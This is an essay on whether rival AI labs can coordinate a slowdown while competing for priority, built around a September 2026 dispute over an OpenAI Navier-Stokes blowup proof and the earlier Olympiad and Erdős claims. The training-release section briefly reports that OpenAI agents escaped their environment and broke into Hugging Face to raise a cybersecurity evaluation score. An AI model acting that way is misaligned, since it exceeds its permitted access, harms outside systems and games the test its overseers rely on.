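# Whether AI labs can coordinate a slowdown when they compete over priority on research results

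## What priority is, what a slowdown would restrict, and how the two are connected

Priority, in science, is recognition as the first to make a discovery or prove a result. Scientists have fought over it for centuries, and now that AI systems produce research results, the companies that build those systems do too. The few companies that build the most capable general AI models are called frontier labs. Two of them, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), are especially bitter rivals. In September 2026, OpenAI and two mathematicians, one of them an Anthropic employee, disputed credit for work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Four days after the dispute became public, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the labs to slow frontier development together, and rival chief executives agreed.

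A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the rate at which frontier models become more capable. A pause is a slowdown in which work on making them more capable stops for a time. Since September 2026, the labs have used the word "pacing", by which they mean something milder than a pause. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means that companies take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators confirm it.

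Within a single week, companies that were disputing who had been first also offered to give up some of the speed that lets them get results before their competitors.

### Why being first is worth so much

Discussions of priority usually start with *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*, a 1957 paper by the American sociologist Robert Merton. Merton wanted to know why scientists, including otherwise modest ones, quarrel so often about who was first, and why colleagues with nothing to gain join in. He thought the way science rewards people explained this better than vanity did. Once a scientist publishes a finding, anyone may use it, and the scientist keeps only the recognition for having found it. Colleagues give that recognition to whoever was first. The second finder may have worked as long and as well, but gets little because they added nothing new to science.

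*The reward system of science*, a later scholarly summary, places this within Merton's broader account of science. In that account, the goal of science is to extend certified knowledge, and its norms serve that goal. One of them is the common ownership of findings, which Merton called "communism". Scientists who follow the norms are rewarded with recognition, so they have to publish to receive it.

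Another is that races are common. In 1961 Merton argued, in a passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, that all discoveries are in principle "multiples", meaning that more than one person makes them or would have made them. On that view, a discovery made only once needs explaining. If this is even roughly right, most researchers run the risk of being scooped, which means that someone else working on the same result publishes it first. Merton also observed that when two people find the same thing, the better-known one tends to get more of the credit, which will usually favour a lab over a university mathematician.

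Merton was writing about people, though, and a company does not depend on prizes or the esteem of its colleagues. The Navier-Stokes problem carries a $1 million award from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which OpenAI said it did not intend to claim. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company's executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI's agents produced 300 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models write) across all the problems they attempted. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that these would cost about $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest released model. About 130 billion of those tokens went on Navier-Stokes, or about $6.5 million at the same rate. OpenAI's own costs may well have been lower than its list prices, but the prize does not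 explain the effort on any of these figures.

Publicity explains more of it. Gizmodo's *The Fight Over OpenAI's Math Breakthrough* quoted an anonymous commenter who thought OpenAI needed a headline before someone else got the credit. That is an onlooker's guess, but Mills reported that OpenAI presented the result as evidence of how quickly its best systems were improving. Solving a famous open problem is unusually good evidence of this, because the answer can't have been in the model's training data, and because people who could not interpret a benchmark score understand that mathematicians had been stuck for a long time. A second solution is much weaker evidence, because the second model might have had access to the first solution. Merton's rule about the second finder therefore holds for labs too, though for a different reason.

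Being first should also help a lab attract researchers and investors. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (2025) described $100 million pay packages for top researchers and billion-dollar bets on data centres, and a theorem gives a lab a result to show both groups. How much one theorem would influence either group is guesswork. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave curiosity as a motive, saying that after hearing Anthropic's models had solved a major problem, "we were curious if ours could do it too."

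Contests of this sort also move faster than they used to, partly because of Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI model can write out a proof so that a computer can check every step. Outsiders can trust a Lean proof without waiting for experts to read it, so a rival who is a week behind can no longer hope that referees will find an error. The proof doesn't show who had the idea first, though. OpenAI's agents reached their Navier-Stokes result after about 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17, according to the company's announcement, which Willison quoted. Quanta Magazine reported that the check gave mathematicians confidence in what was by far the most important proof an AI model had yet produced.

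### Training, release and publication

A lab can hold back the training of stronger models, the release of models it has already trained, or the publication of results. These restraints have quite different effects, and a slowdown mainly concerns training.

OpenAI held back training in the summer of 2026. Its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had left their intended environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Axios' later *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) said the pause covered parts of frontier development.

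The Navier-Stokes proof came from an unreleased internal system that OpenAI called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", a model it had released only five days earlier. It is unclear whether OpenAI was holding the stronger system back out of caution or had not finished preparing it. By November, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing over whether to keep future models for internal use or not to train them at all, according to an Axios report that cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates and was relayed in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026).

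A lab can publish a result without disclosing how it got there. The day after OpenAI's announcement, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit complained in *A Modest Proposal* (2026) that such announcements had been coming with no information about how the lab achieved the result. Woit thought people should ask about that, and not only about whether the proof was correct or understandable.

Of these, only a limit on training directly slows the growth of capabilities. A lab could release nothing for a year and still speed up, because it can use its unreleased models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. Amodei's first reason for pacing is AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Secrecy about methods may slow a lab's rivals, but not the lab itself.

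A lab can establish priority by publishing a result without releasing the model that produced it. OpenAI could be first with a proof from a model that no customer had ever used. A rule against releasing dangerous models would therefore barely affect the competition for priority, while a limit on training would affect it directly. OpenAI said in its announcement that its Navier-Stokes effort was prompted by rumours about other people's work and a "step change in performance" of its internal model. If one lab stops improving its models while the others continue, it should expect the others to solve the next few famous problems first.

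Priority gives a lab a strong reason not to pause alone, but a much weaker reason to reject a slowdown that binds every lab. If all the labs slow by the same amount, the order among them need not change, and whoever would have found a theorem can still find it first, a little later. The lab in second place may still object if it was about to overtake the leader.

Labs' desire for credit would also make violations of an agreement slightly easier to detect. A lab that kept training in secret would have to publish its model's results to claim priority for them, and a startling proof would lead others to ask about the model behind it. Such a proof would be unreliable evidence of secret training, since a lab could also get one by using far more computing power on an old model.

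### From a quarrel over credit to a forecast about a slowdown

On the pessimistic reading of September 2026, labs that cannot agree on who gets credit for a theorem will not agree to slow down. Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, made a broader claim while news of the dispute was still breaking. Romero wrote that when the stakes are high enough, the top labs "immediately throw away the possibility of cooperative coordination", because their executives are enemies who count the other side's gain as a loss. Romero did not mention a slowdown, but if the claim is true of cooperation in general, it is also true of cooperation on a slowdown.

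Anyone who predicts from a dispute over priority that labs will fail to coordinate a slowdown must assume that the same people decide in both cases, that they have the same motives, and that distrust from the dispute carries over to negotiations about a slowdown. Each assumption is doubtful in some respects.

The inference is partly right about who decides. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had launched its effort after hearing the rumours, so the contest was hardly a private matter among mathematicians. But Gizmodo reported that a researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, handled the talks over authorship, and a researcher does not set the pace of a company's training runs. Bubeck's role also fits poorly with Romero's own picture, in which the employees are often friends and the executives are the hostile ones.

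A slowdown would involve chief executives and probably governments. Amodei expects some useful forms of coordination to be legally difficult without government support. That same week, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause, arguing that China would not join one.

The small number of people at the top can also be a reason for optimism. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) named four leaders who say that AI poses a huge risk while they race to build it (Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Amodei) and asked what exactly would stop them if they met and decided on a mutual pause. Grace wrote this in April, before any of them had publicly tried. The post contains more pointed questions than argument and covers verification only briefly, but it is a fair reply to anyone who treats the race as beyond human control.

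The inference looks weakest on motives, because labs may have a reason to accept a slowdown but have no comparable reason to concede credit for a result. Credit for a theorem is close to a fixed sum, so what one side gains, the other mostly loses. A slowdown could leave every lab better off, provided that its leaders believe what they have been saying about the danger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved the problem of aligning and monitoring its models well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

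Romero would answer that hatred has changed the payoffs. Taken literally, this answer has an implausible consequence. Suppose an outcome is worth *a* to one lab and *b* to the other, and each lab cares only about the difference. The first then values the outcome at *a* − *b* and the second at *b* − *a*. These values always add up to zero, so no agreement can please both. But each lab would also be as content with a catastrophe that ruined both equally as with a peaceful tie, which is hard to believe of anyone. A milder rivalry would make a deal harder without ruling it out. If each lab counts its rival's gain at half weight, so that the first values the outcome at *a* − *b*/2, a slowdown that benefits both by the same amount is again worth having for both.

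AI lab leaders who say they support a slowdown may not mean it, which seems to be the real problem with easy optimism about coordination. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out on X that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken state proposals for mandatory safety audits.

The remaining connection is distrust. An agreement to slow down requires each lab to believe that the others are slowing too, which is harder for a lab that suspects its rival of acting unfairly over credit for a theorem. But the distrust is much older than the dispute over the theorem. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* says relations began to worsen in late 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and spoke briefly with Amodei about merging the two companies under Amodei's leadership. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's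 leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the split between the companies for the race towards more powerful models. If these accounts are right, the credit dispute was a symptom of existing distrust, and it matters less to a forecast of whether labs can coordinate a slowdown than its timing suggests.

Despite the rift, OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other access in 2025 to versions of their models with fewer safeguards, so that each could test the other's for safety, TechCrunch reported. The exchange was modest and neither company lost its place in the race by making it, so little should be concluded from it. It does show that two labs on bad terms can carry out a limited bargain when each can see what it is getting. Outside inspection might make a larger bargain possible in the same way.

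One quarrel over credit is evidence that the labs will fail to cooperate only if groups that fail quarrel over credit more than groups that succeed. If Merton was right that races are normal in science, researchers who later cooperated well will also have had many such quarrels, so one more is weak evidence. The labs' leaders did endorse a slowdown within days, which Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called "a rare moment" of agreement. But carrying out a slowdown may be much harder than endorsing one.

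### What evidence could settle it

Recent contests between labs, starting with the Navier-Stokes dispute, show who makes the decisions and how far a company will go to be first, but there are few cases and the participants contradict one another. Game theory can identify the payoffs that would make an agreement last and how much the parties would need to see of each other's actions, but someone still has to establish whether the labs meet those conditions. Studies of academic scientists have measured the penalty for coming second and the damage that haste does to the work, but both effects may be different for companies.

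History helps answer whether distrust carries over. Old priority disputes show how rivals came to terms or failed to. Research moratoria, in which researchers agree to stop a defined kind of work until stated conditions are met, are a closer parallel because competing scientists had to give up chances to be first. The most direct evidence is what the labs themselves have held back or promised to hold back, though most of that record dates from 2026 and much of it consists of promises. Even labs that trusted one another would still have to settle who stops first and who checks compliance, and find a form of agreement that competition law allows.

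## The Navier-Stokes dispute of September 2026

### The prize problem and its versions

The Navier-Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft and forecasters to predict the weather, but for most of two centuries nobody knew whether the equations could break down. They would do so in a "blowup", where a fluid that starts out moving smoothly reaches infinite speed somewhere in a finite time. Howlett (2026), in *Humans and AI race to 'blow up' math's toughest equations*, compared this to a tiny tornado suddenly swirling through a cup of coffee. No real fluid can reach infinite speed, so a blowup would be a failure of the equations. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems.

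Two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, Lei and Ren (2026), in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, write the equations as

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* + ∇*p* = Δ*u* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* is its pressure, Δ*u* accounts for viscosity (the fluid's internal friction), and *f* is any outside force, such as gravity or a propeller. The condition ∇ · *u* = 0 means the fluid cannot be compressed. Without the Δ*u* term, these become the Euler equations. When *f* is zero, mathematicians call the problem "unforced".

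Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the Clay Institute's official statement, which lists four results that would settle the question. Under statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. Under C and D, some fluid blows up, and an outside force is allowed if it is smooth, meaning it can be differentiated any number of times. A and C concern unbounded space, while B and D concern a space that repeats. OpenAI proved C and D.

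An outside force *f* lets a mathematician work backwards by picking any flow that blows up, putting it into the equations and defining *f* as whatever is left over. The flow then solves the equations automatically. Usually the force becomes infinite too, so the fluid blows up only because it was pushed infinitely hard. The hard part is finding a flow in which the other terms grow without limit but cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth. In the solution that OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes, a fluid at rest forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches long and thin. If the blowup comes at time *t* = 1, Lei and Ren show that the top speed just beforehand is at least a constant times (1 − *t*)^(−(1+δ)/2), where δ is a positive number below 1/200. The total energy stays finite throughout.

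Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, developed this approach, not OpenAI or its rivals. Their work on it took several years, starting with Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation, and Fefferman called the two of them the heroes of the story. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they stack an infinite sequence of "layers", each of them a harmless solution, so that the combined flow contains a singularity. By 2023 they had a blowup of the Euler equations, but adding up the layers had made the force rough. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) states that the bounds on their force guarantee one derivative in space but not a second. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa also worked with their colleague Zheng to extend the method to a version of Navier-Stokes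 with much weaker friction.

Mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic made the force smooth for the Euler equations, and OpenAI's agents did the same for the Navier-Stokes equations.

| Equations | Outside force | Who announced a blowup |
|---|---|---|
| Euler (no friction) | Smooth | Alpöge and Buckmaster, September 7 |
| Euler | None | OpenAI, September 8 |
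| Navier-Stokes | Smooth | OpenAI, September 8 |
| Navier-Stokes | None | Alpöge and Buckmaster, by late November |

### From the August results to the rumour

Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked together for about a year, making slow progress for most of it. In a four-page public statement, Buckmaster later called the work a purely personal collaboration in which neither of their employers had any official part. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, 2026), a paper on a simpler equation for fluid in porous rock or sand, describes how its authors divided the work with the models. Claude identified the key elements of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's proof and reproduced it. The authors supplied ideas for making the force smooth, and the models kept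 track of the constants.

On August 15, 2026, the pair obtained blowups with smooth forcing for the Euler equations and the related Boussinesq equations. They verified the proof in Lean on August 22. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent "the most horrendous I have ever read", and the two began rewriting it so that people could follow it.

A rumour spread that Anthropic had solved a Millennium problem. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research group Epoch AI, tried to trace it and posted what he found. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026) collects his findings with other posts from those days. Glazer first heard the story third-hand from an OpenAI employee, and then heard that there were two problems. None of the people spreading it at OpenAI could trace it to anyone outside the company. Glazer understood the original rumour to be that Claude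 had proved both Navier-Stokes and the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, to be true. Almost all of this was wrong. The real result showed that the Euler equations can fail, and it came from two people working privately, who had not yet finished when the rumour spread.

OpenAI says it heard the rumour on Tuesday, September 1, and launched an effort on all the open Millennium problems. On Thursday, September 3, Buckmaster emailed a prominent mathematician at OpenAI. Alpöge had received tips that information about the pair's progress had reached the company, and Buckmaster wanted to correct the story before it grew. He wrote that the work was personal and that they would soon post results they were confident in, but he did not say which theorem they had proved. The mathematician replied the same day that any details would be useful "to avoid competing here" and that OpenAI would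 be happy to provide computing power.

OpenAI's agents were already running by then. The reply, as Buckmaster quoted it, did not mention this, though whoever wrote it may not have known. On Friday, OpenAI asked to meet Buckmaster that day, and he proposed the following week.

### How OpenAI ran its effort

OpenAI had started training a new internal model on August 28 and wanted to see what it could do. The company assigned separate groups of agents to the different versions of each problem. For Navier-Stokes, some groups tried to prove that fluids stay smooth and others looked for a blowup. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

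The agents also had easier problems to try. Nearly 100 of them spent about 50 hours on the unforced Euler equations and found a blowup, which surprised OpenAI. The company then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier-Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to build on. Staff used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. Partway through, they switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model. A group with about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof on Saturday, September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

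Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, told Alpöge that the model had done this "with very little human input". Buckmaster objected that a whole team had worked on the problem with an enormous amount of computing power, as had come out on a call. Both descriptions can be fair. According to OpenAI's own account, people chose problems, moved agents and passed results between groups. Bubeck also said that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed much to the mathematics.

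### The calls of September 6

By Sunday, September 6, OpenAI had a Lean proof and wanted to talk immediately. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* quotes Bubeck's first text to Alpöge: "All the academic accolades for this historic result goes to you and Tristan." Bubeck offered to share everything, including the prompts. Alpöge asked which theorem OpenAI was claiming. He did not join the two calls that Bubeck and a colleague held with Buckmaster that afternoon.

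Because of the rumour, OpenAI thought the pair had solved Navier-Stokes first, and Bubeck offered a joint announcement to recognise this. On the call, he learned that they had solved only Euler. The two sides therefore had no common result on which OpenAI could concede priority, and they had to improvise.

Buckmaster reported two proposals. Under one, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post Navier-Stokes the next day. Under the other, once the Euler result was out, Buckmaster alone would write the paper presenting the Navier-Stokes proof and acknowledge that an OpenAI model had found it. Altman later described much the same offer, in which the pair could go first, OpenAI would suggest that they receive the prize, and Buckmaster could be lead author on a rewrite of the proof. The offer looked generous, since it gave much of the credit for a very famous result to people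 who had not proved it.

Buckmaster refused both. The direction OpenAI had taken made him suspicious because he and Alpöge had quietly chosen to attack the prize problem through a smooth outside force, and he knew of almost nobody else doing so. When he heard the word "forced", he wrote, "it was a bright red flag." Posting on successive days would have made the two results look like a friendly coincidence. According to eChai's summary of his statement, he felt that keeping quiet would let a series of announcements convey something he knew to be false. Writing the paper alone would have meant leaving out the colleague he had worked with for a year.

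Alpöge's employer was the main obstacle to a joint paper. Buckmaster wrote that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship and complained that everything would be simple if Alpöge did not work at Anthropic. Bubeck agrees that he made a remark of that kind, but says he "never ever" asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. These accounts may describe the same conversation. If "authorship" meant authorship of the Navier-Stokes paper, Bubeck was not trying to take away anything Alpöge already had. But he was still proposing to split up two collaborators and reward one of them.

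Bubeck had other reasons for treating Alpöge as a competitor. He says the pair admitted using internal Anthropic models on their Euler proof, and that Alpöge's posts on X had made the project look at least partly like Anthropic's. He had also wanted to offer the pair OpenAI's unreleased model so they could try to extend their work from Euler to Navier-Stokes themselves, but he did not know how to give a rival's employee access to it. Alpöge's absence from the calls added to Bubeck's feeling that he was negotiating with Anthropic by proxy. These worries are understandable for a company that guards its technology, but they would have applied much less to posting the two results together.

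At the end of the conversation, Buckmaster said he would go public with what had happened if OpenAI released its result as it proposed, and Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Buckmaster took this as a threat. Bubeck says he was responding to "a litany of slander" and a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press, and that he withdrew the remark immediately. He later apologised publicly for an "extremely poor choice of words". Altman, who had spent much of that weekend talking to the team, backed him within half an hour, writing that everyone at OpenAI had "acted with integrity and generosity throughout". TNW noted that no independent process had tested either account.

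Two days after the calls, Alpöge wrote that he would have been glad to collaborate and did not care about authorship of the Navier-Stokes step, though Buckmaster would disagree with him on that. He was put off when he heard that OpenAI had offered a Millennium Prize if he would leave the paper. He thought this was a shame because he liked many people at OpenAI and the idea of the labs cooperating. Alpöge might therefore have given up the authorship that caused the dispute if OpenAI had asked him differently.

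Just before midnight on Monday, September 7, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted their papers, and Buckmaster published his statement. OpenAI released its proof about 12 hours later. The timing was almost exactly what Buckmaster had turned down in the first proposal, with the pair's Euler result followed the next day by OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result. OpenAI also recognised the pair's priority on forced Euler, as it had offered to do. Because the talks failed, the two sides had no shared account of how the work had happened.

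### What OpenAI could have learned from the pair

Buckmaster wrote that he had not seen OpenAI's proof and did not know how its model had found it or whether the company had used his data. He added, "I am not accusing anyone of anything," though many readers took him to be accusing OpenAI of stealing his work. He did claim that OpenAI had started only after information about his work reached it. The company agrees that a rumour prompted it to start, but the two sides disagree about what else reached it.

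OpenAI may have learned which approach the pair were taking. The rumour that Glazer traced, that someone had proved Navier-Stokes true, would have been little help, because anyone who believed it would have looked for a proof that fluids stay smooth. OpenAI says it tried every version of the problem, but Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, wrote on September 8 that the company had pursued a path "partly based on rumors of a strategy that might work". Bryan was defending OpenAI against the charge of training on the pair's prompts, and did not say how he knew.

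The proofs don't settle this. At a press briefing covered in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck said that the model had solved Euler by totally different means from the pair's, but the magazine reported that the model's Navier-Stokes solution followed a similar method. OpenAI's announcement said that the proofs "differ significantly". After starting to read OpenAI's proof, Alpöge thought it looked closer to another Euler proof that he and Buckmaster had not published. The resemblance is less suspicious than it sounds, because two groups that start from the same papers will often produce similar proofs. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method years before, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

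The other possibility is that the pair's drafts helped train the model. The pair had put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster asked on the call whether OpenAI had trained on those sessions, and he says he did not get an answer. OpenAI said in its announcement that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It conceded that, "while unlikely", it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

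A day later, OpenAI was much firmer. It told the *New York Times* that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. If that is right, it clears OpenAI of the most serious suspicion, because those two months include the August breakthrough. The statement does not cover earlier drafts or anything Alpöge typed into OpenAI's products. Those would have contained less of the final argument but might still have shown which direction the pair had chosen.

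OpenAI's announcement said the company had been training the model since August 28, from which Buckmaster inferred that it had used training data from after he and Alpöge found their result. But the announcement gives only the date training started, not the dates of the data. Whether OpenAI could have trained on the pair's sessions also depends on the kind of account they used. Mills reported that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, and that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. TNW listed what would settle the matter: which products and plans the pair had used, whether their data was eligible for training, and the agents' logs, if OpenAI released them. No public finding or settlement appears to have resolved it since.

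### What happened to the credit

OpenAI's proof held up. It is 166 pages long, with 616,000 lines of Lean, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, an essay by Gamburd (2026), a mathematician at the City University of New York. When Gamburd wrote, soon after the release, nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole text. Lei and Ren have since explained the construction in two papers and published a simplified proof, dated November 27. The European Mathematical Society called the result a milestone in the history of mathematics (*EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement*, 2026), while 25 Fields Medal winners signed a declaration criticising how AI companies approach mathematics.

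Specialists were less impressed by the choice of problem. Most groups had been working on unforced fluids, to learn whether a fluid could blow up without a contrived external force. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported that three mathematicians had proved in mid-September that OpenAI's method could never work without the force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said that the main problem remained open even though the Clay problem was settled.

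Buckmaster and Alpöge then worked on that main problem. Lei and Ren cite them as announcing a blowup of the Navier-Stokes equations with no outside force, and *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (2026) lists their manuscript as "Finite-time blow-up for the Navier-Stokes equations". OpenAI was first to the version that satisfies the prize rules, but within three months Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a proof of the version that specialists care about more. For them, at least, coming second in September did much less damage than it must have seemed to at the time.

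### How a rumour led to a race

OpenAI launched its effort on the day it heard that a rival might have succeeded. Nobody there had confirmed the story, and it was mostly false. The new model gave the company another reason to try hard problems, so it might well have attempted Navier-Stokes that autumn anyway. But by Altman's account, it started when it did because of the rumours.

The same thing could happen under an agreement to slow down. A lab that hears that a competitor has secretly resumed training may feel it has only days to respond, whether or not the report is true. Economists use the term pre-emption for acting early out of fear that someone else will. A lab would need a quick and trusted way to check such a rumour, and in September OpenAI had only a private email exchange and gossip from a group chat.

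Buckmaster's email was an attempt to provide the facts, but it failed, partly because it did not say that the pair had solved only Euler or describe their method. It told OpenAI mainly that they were about to publish. OpenAI still believed that they had solved Navier-Stokes, and its run continued. Buckmaster's caution was understandable. If he had explained that they had solved only Euler, OpenAI would have learned that the prize was still open, and it had far more computing power to pursue it. If he had described the method, he would have given away his one advantage. OpenAI was hardly more open, since it asked for details in order to avoid competing but, by his account, did not tell him that it was already competing. If both sides had disclosed everything on September 3, they might have started a joint project.

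Timing made a bargain even harder. By the time the sides talked, OpenAI had finished and could no longer offer to stop work, so they could negotiate only over credit and the order of release. Buckmaster had twice asked to wait until the following week, and a few days' delay would have done OpenAI little harm unless it feared that someone else would announce first. Negotiators trying to arrange a slowdown would be in a better position if they met before the training run ended.

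The race also lowered the quality of what the pair published. They had decided to spend weeks on a readable argument rather than rush out a Lean certificate with an unpolished preprint. Instead they released three results in a hurry, and Buckmaster apologised that the Euler paper could "only be described as AI slop". They held back a fourth, on Navier-Stokes with weaker friction, because its Lean check had not finished. *No. 025*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science (Torres, 2026), summarises a post in which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow observed that Lean proofs now work as timestamps in priority disputes. If so, Lean probably limited the harm by letting the pair claim their results without leaving their correctness in doubt, but it did not make the papers readable. When they posted their later paper on porous media, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu wrote that the proofs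 of the Boussinesq and Euler results were still "being prepared".

It is not clear that anyone gained much from the hurry. Alex Gerko, the founder of the trading firm XTX Markets and a funder of AI mathematics prizes, argued in a post collected by eChai Ventures that someone could have reached the result within months, cheaply and on ordinary computers. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, saw no obstacle in principle to extending the pair's method to Navier-Stokes. Gerko suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic stop competing over who could use the most computing power on old mathematical problems. That would be a very small slowdown, with little commercial cost to either company, and a useful test of whether they can manage a larger one.

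The dispute is limited evidence about relations between the two labs because only one of them took part. Buckmaster and Alpöge were working privately, and Buckmaster, who did the talking, had no authority to speak for Anthropic, so he could not have promised that it would hold back a model or a result. The episode is some evidence of how OpenAI reacts when it believes Anthropic is ahead, but almost none of how Anthropic would react in its place. Public cases are also a biased sample. When researchers learn that they have the same result and quietly agree to post on the same day, there is no dispute to report, so how often such talks fail is unknown.

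## Other contests between AI labs over being first

The Navier-Stokes dispute was one of several contests over mathematical results between July 2025 and November 2026. In most of them, someone outside the AI companies asked a company to delay an announcement, correct a claim, disclose what had gone into a model, or leave certain problems alone. These requests were small tests of whether a company would give up some of its speed, and the outcome depended a good deal on how much the company would lose by agreeing.

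### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students attempt six hard problems. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal.

The organisers did not want AI companies to overshadow the students. Harmonic, a startup that builds AI for mathematics, said the organisers had asked the companies taking part officially not to announce their results until July 28, nine days after the closing ceremony. OpenAI announced its score on July 19, within hours of the ceremony. Google DeepMind followed on July 21, and Harmonic waited until July 28.

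The companies gave different accounts of what the organisers had asked. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company had declined an earlier invitation to a version of the contest in Lean and was not an official participant. Before announcing its result, OpenAI spoke to a member of the Olympiad's board, who asked it to wait until the ceremony was over, and it did. Brown said nobody had asked for a longer delay. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote that his company had held back out of respect for the board's original request to all AI labs, and had since received permission to publish. Joseph Myers, one of the coordinators who mark the students' work, reported that coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week.

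These accounts are compatible if OpenAI was given a weaker request than the others because it had stayed outside the official process. It had also come to the contest late, starting its preparation only a few months before the event, according to a Scientific American interview with two members of its team. OpenAI may well have kept its word to the board member, but it still got the first headlines because the longer delay covered only the companies that had agreed to it.

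Google DeepMind waited two days to announce its result and lost the distinction of being first. In return, the Olympiad's own coordinators marked its answers, while OpenAI relied on three former medallists it had recruited itself. Harmonic lost more by waiting, since it announced a week after the news had moved on. Google DeepMind received permission to publish early only after OpenAI had announced. If OpenAI's announcement was the reason, a single company outside the arrangement shortened its largest rival's delay from nine days to two.

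### The Erdős claims and a better-run announcement

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrongly claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems", and also reported progress on 11 more. The problems come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of them open when he died in 1996. The model had found solutions that were already published, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* later recounted. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main online list of the problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Hassabis called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, who would later handle the Navier-Stokes talks for OpenAI, acknowledged that the model had only searched the literature.

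Nobody had asked OpenAI to hold back beforehand. Bloom's correction took a few sentences, and the company had little choice but to accept it because anyone could look up the older papers. Published papers make false claims to priority easy to correct in mathematics, but there is no similar public record for checking a lab's claim that it has slowed its training.

OpenAI was more careful the next time it had a big result. In May 2026, one of its internal models disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI gave several mathematicians early access and published their reactions, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). Tim Gowers, a Fields Medallist, called the result a milestone, and Bloom helped to verify it. OpenAI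 probably lost a little time by showing the proof to outsiders first, but it gained endorsements from people whom its rivals' staff respect. No rival seems to have been close behind, though, so the delay carried little risk.

### Andreas Thom's questions about ChatGPT

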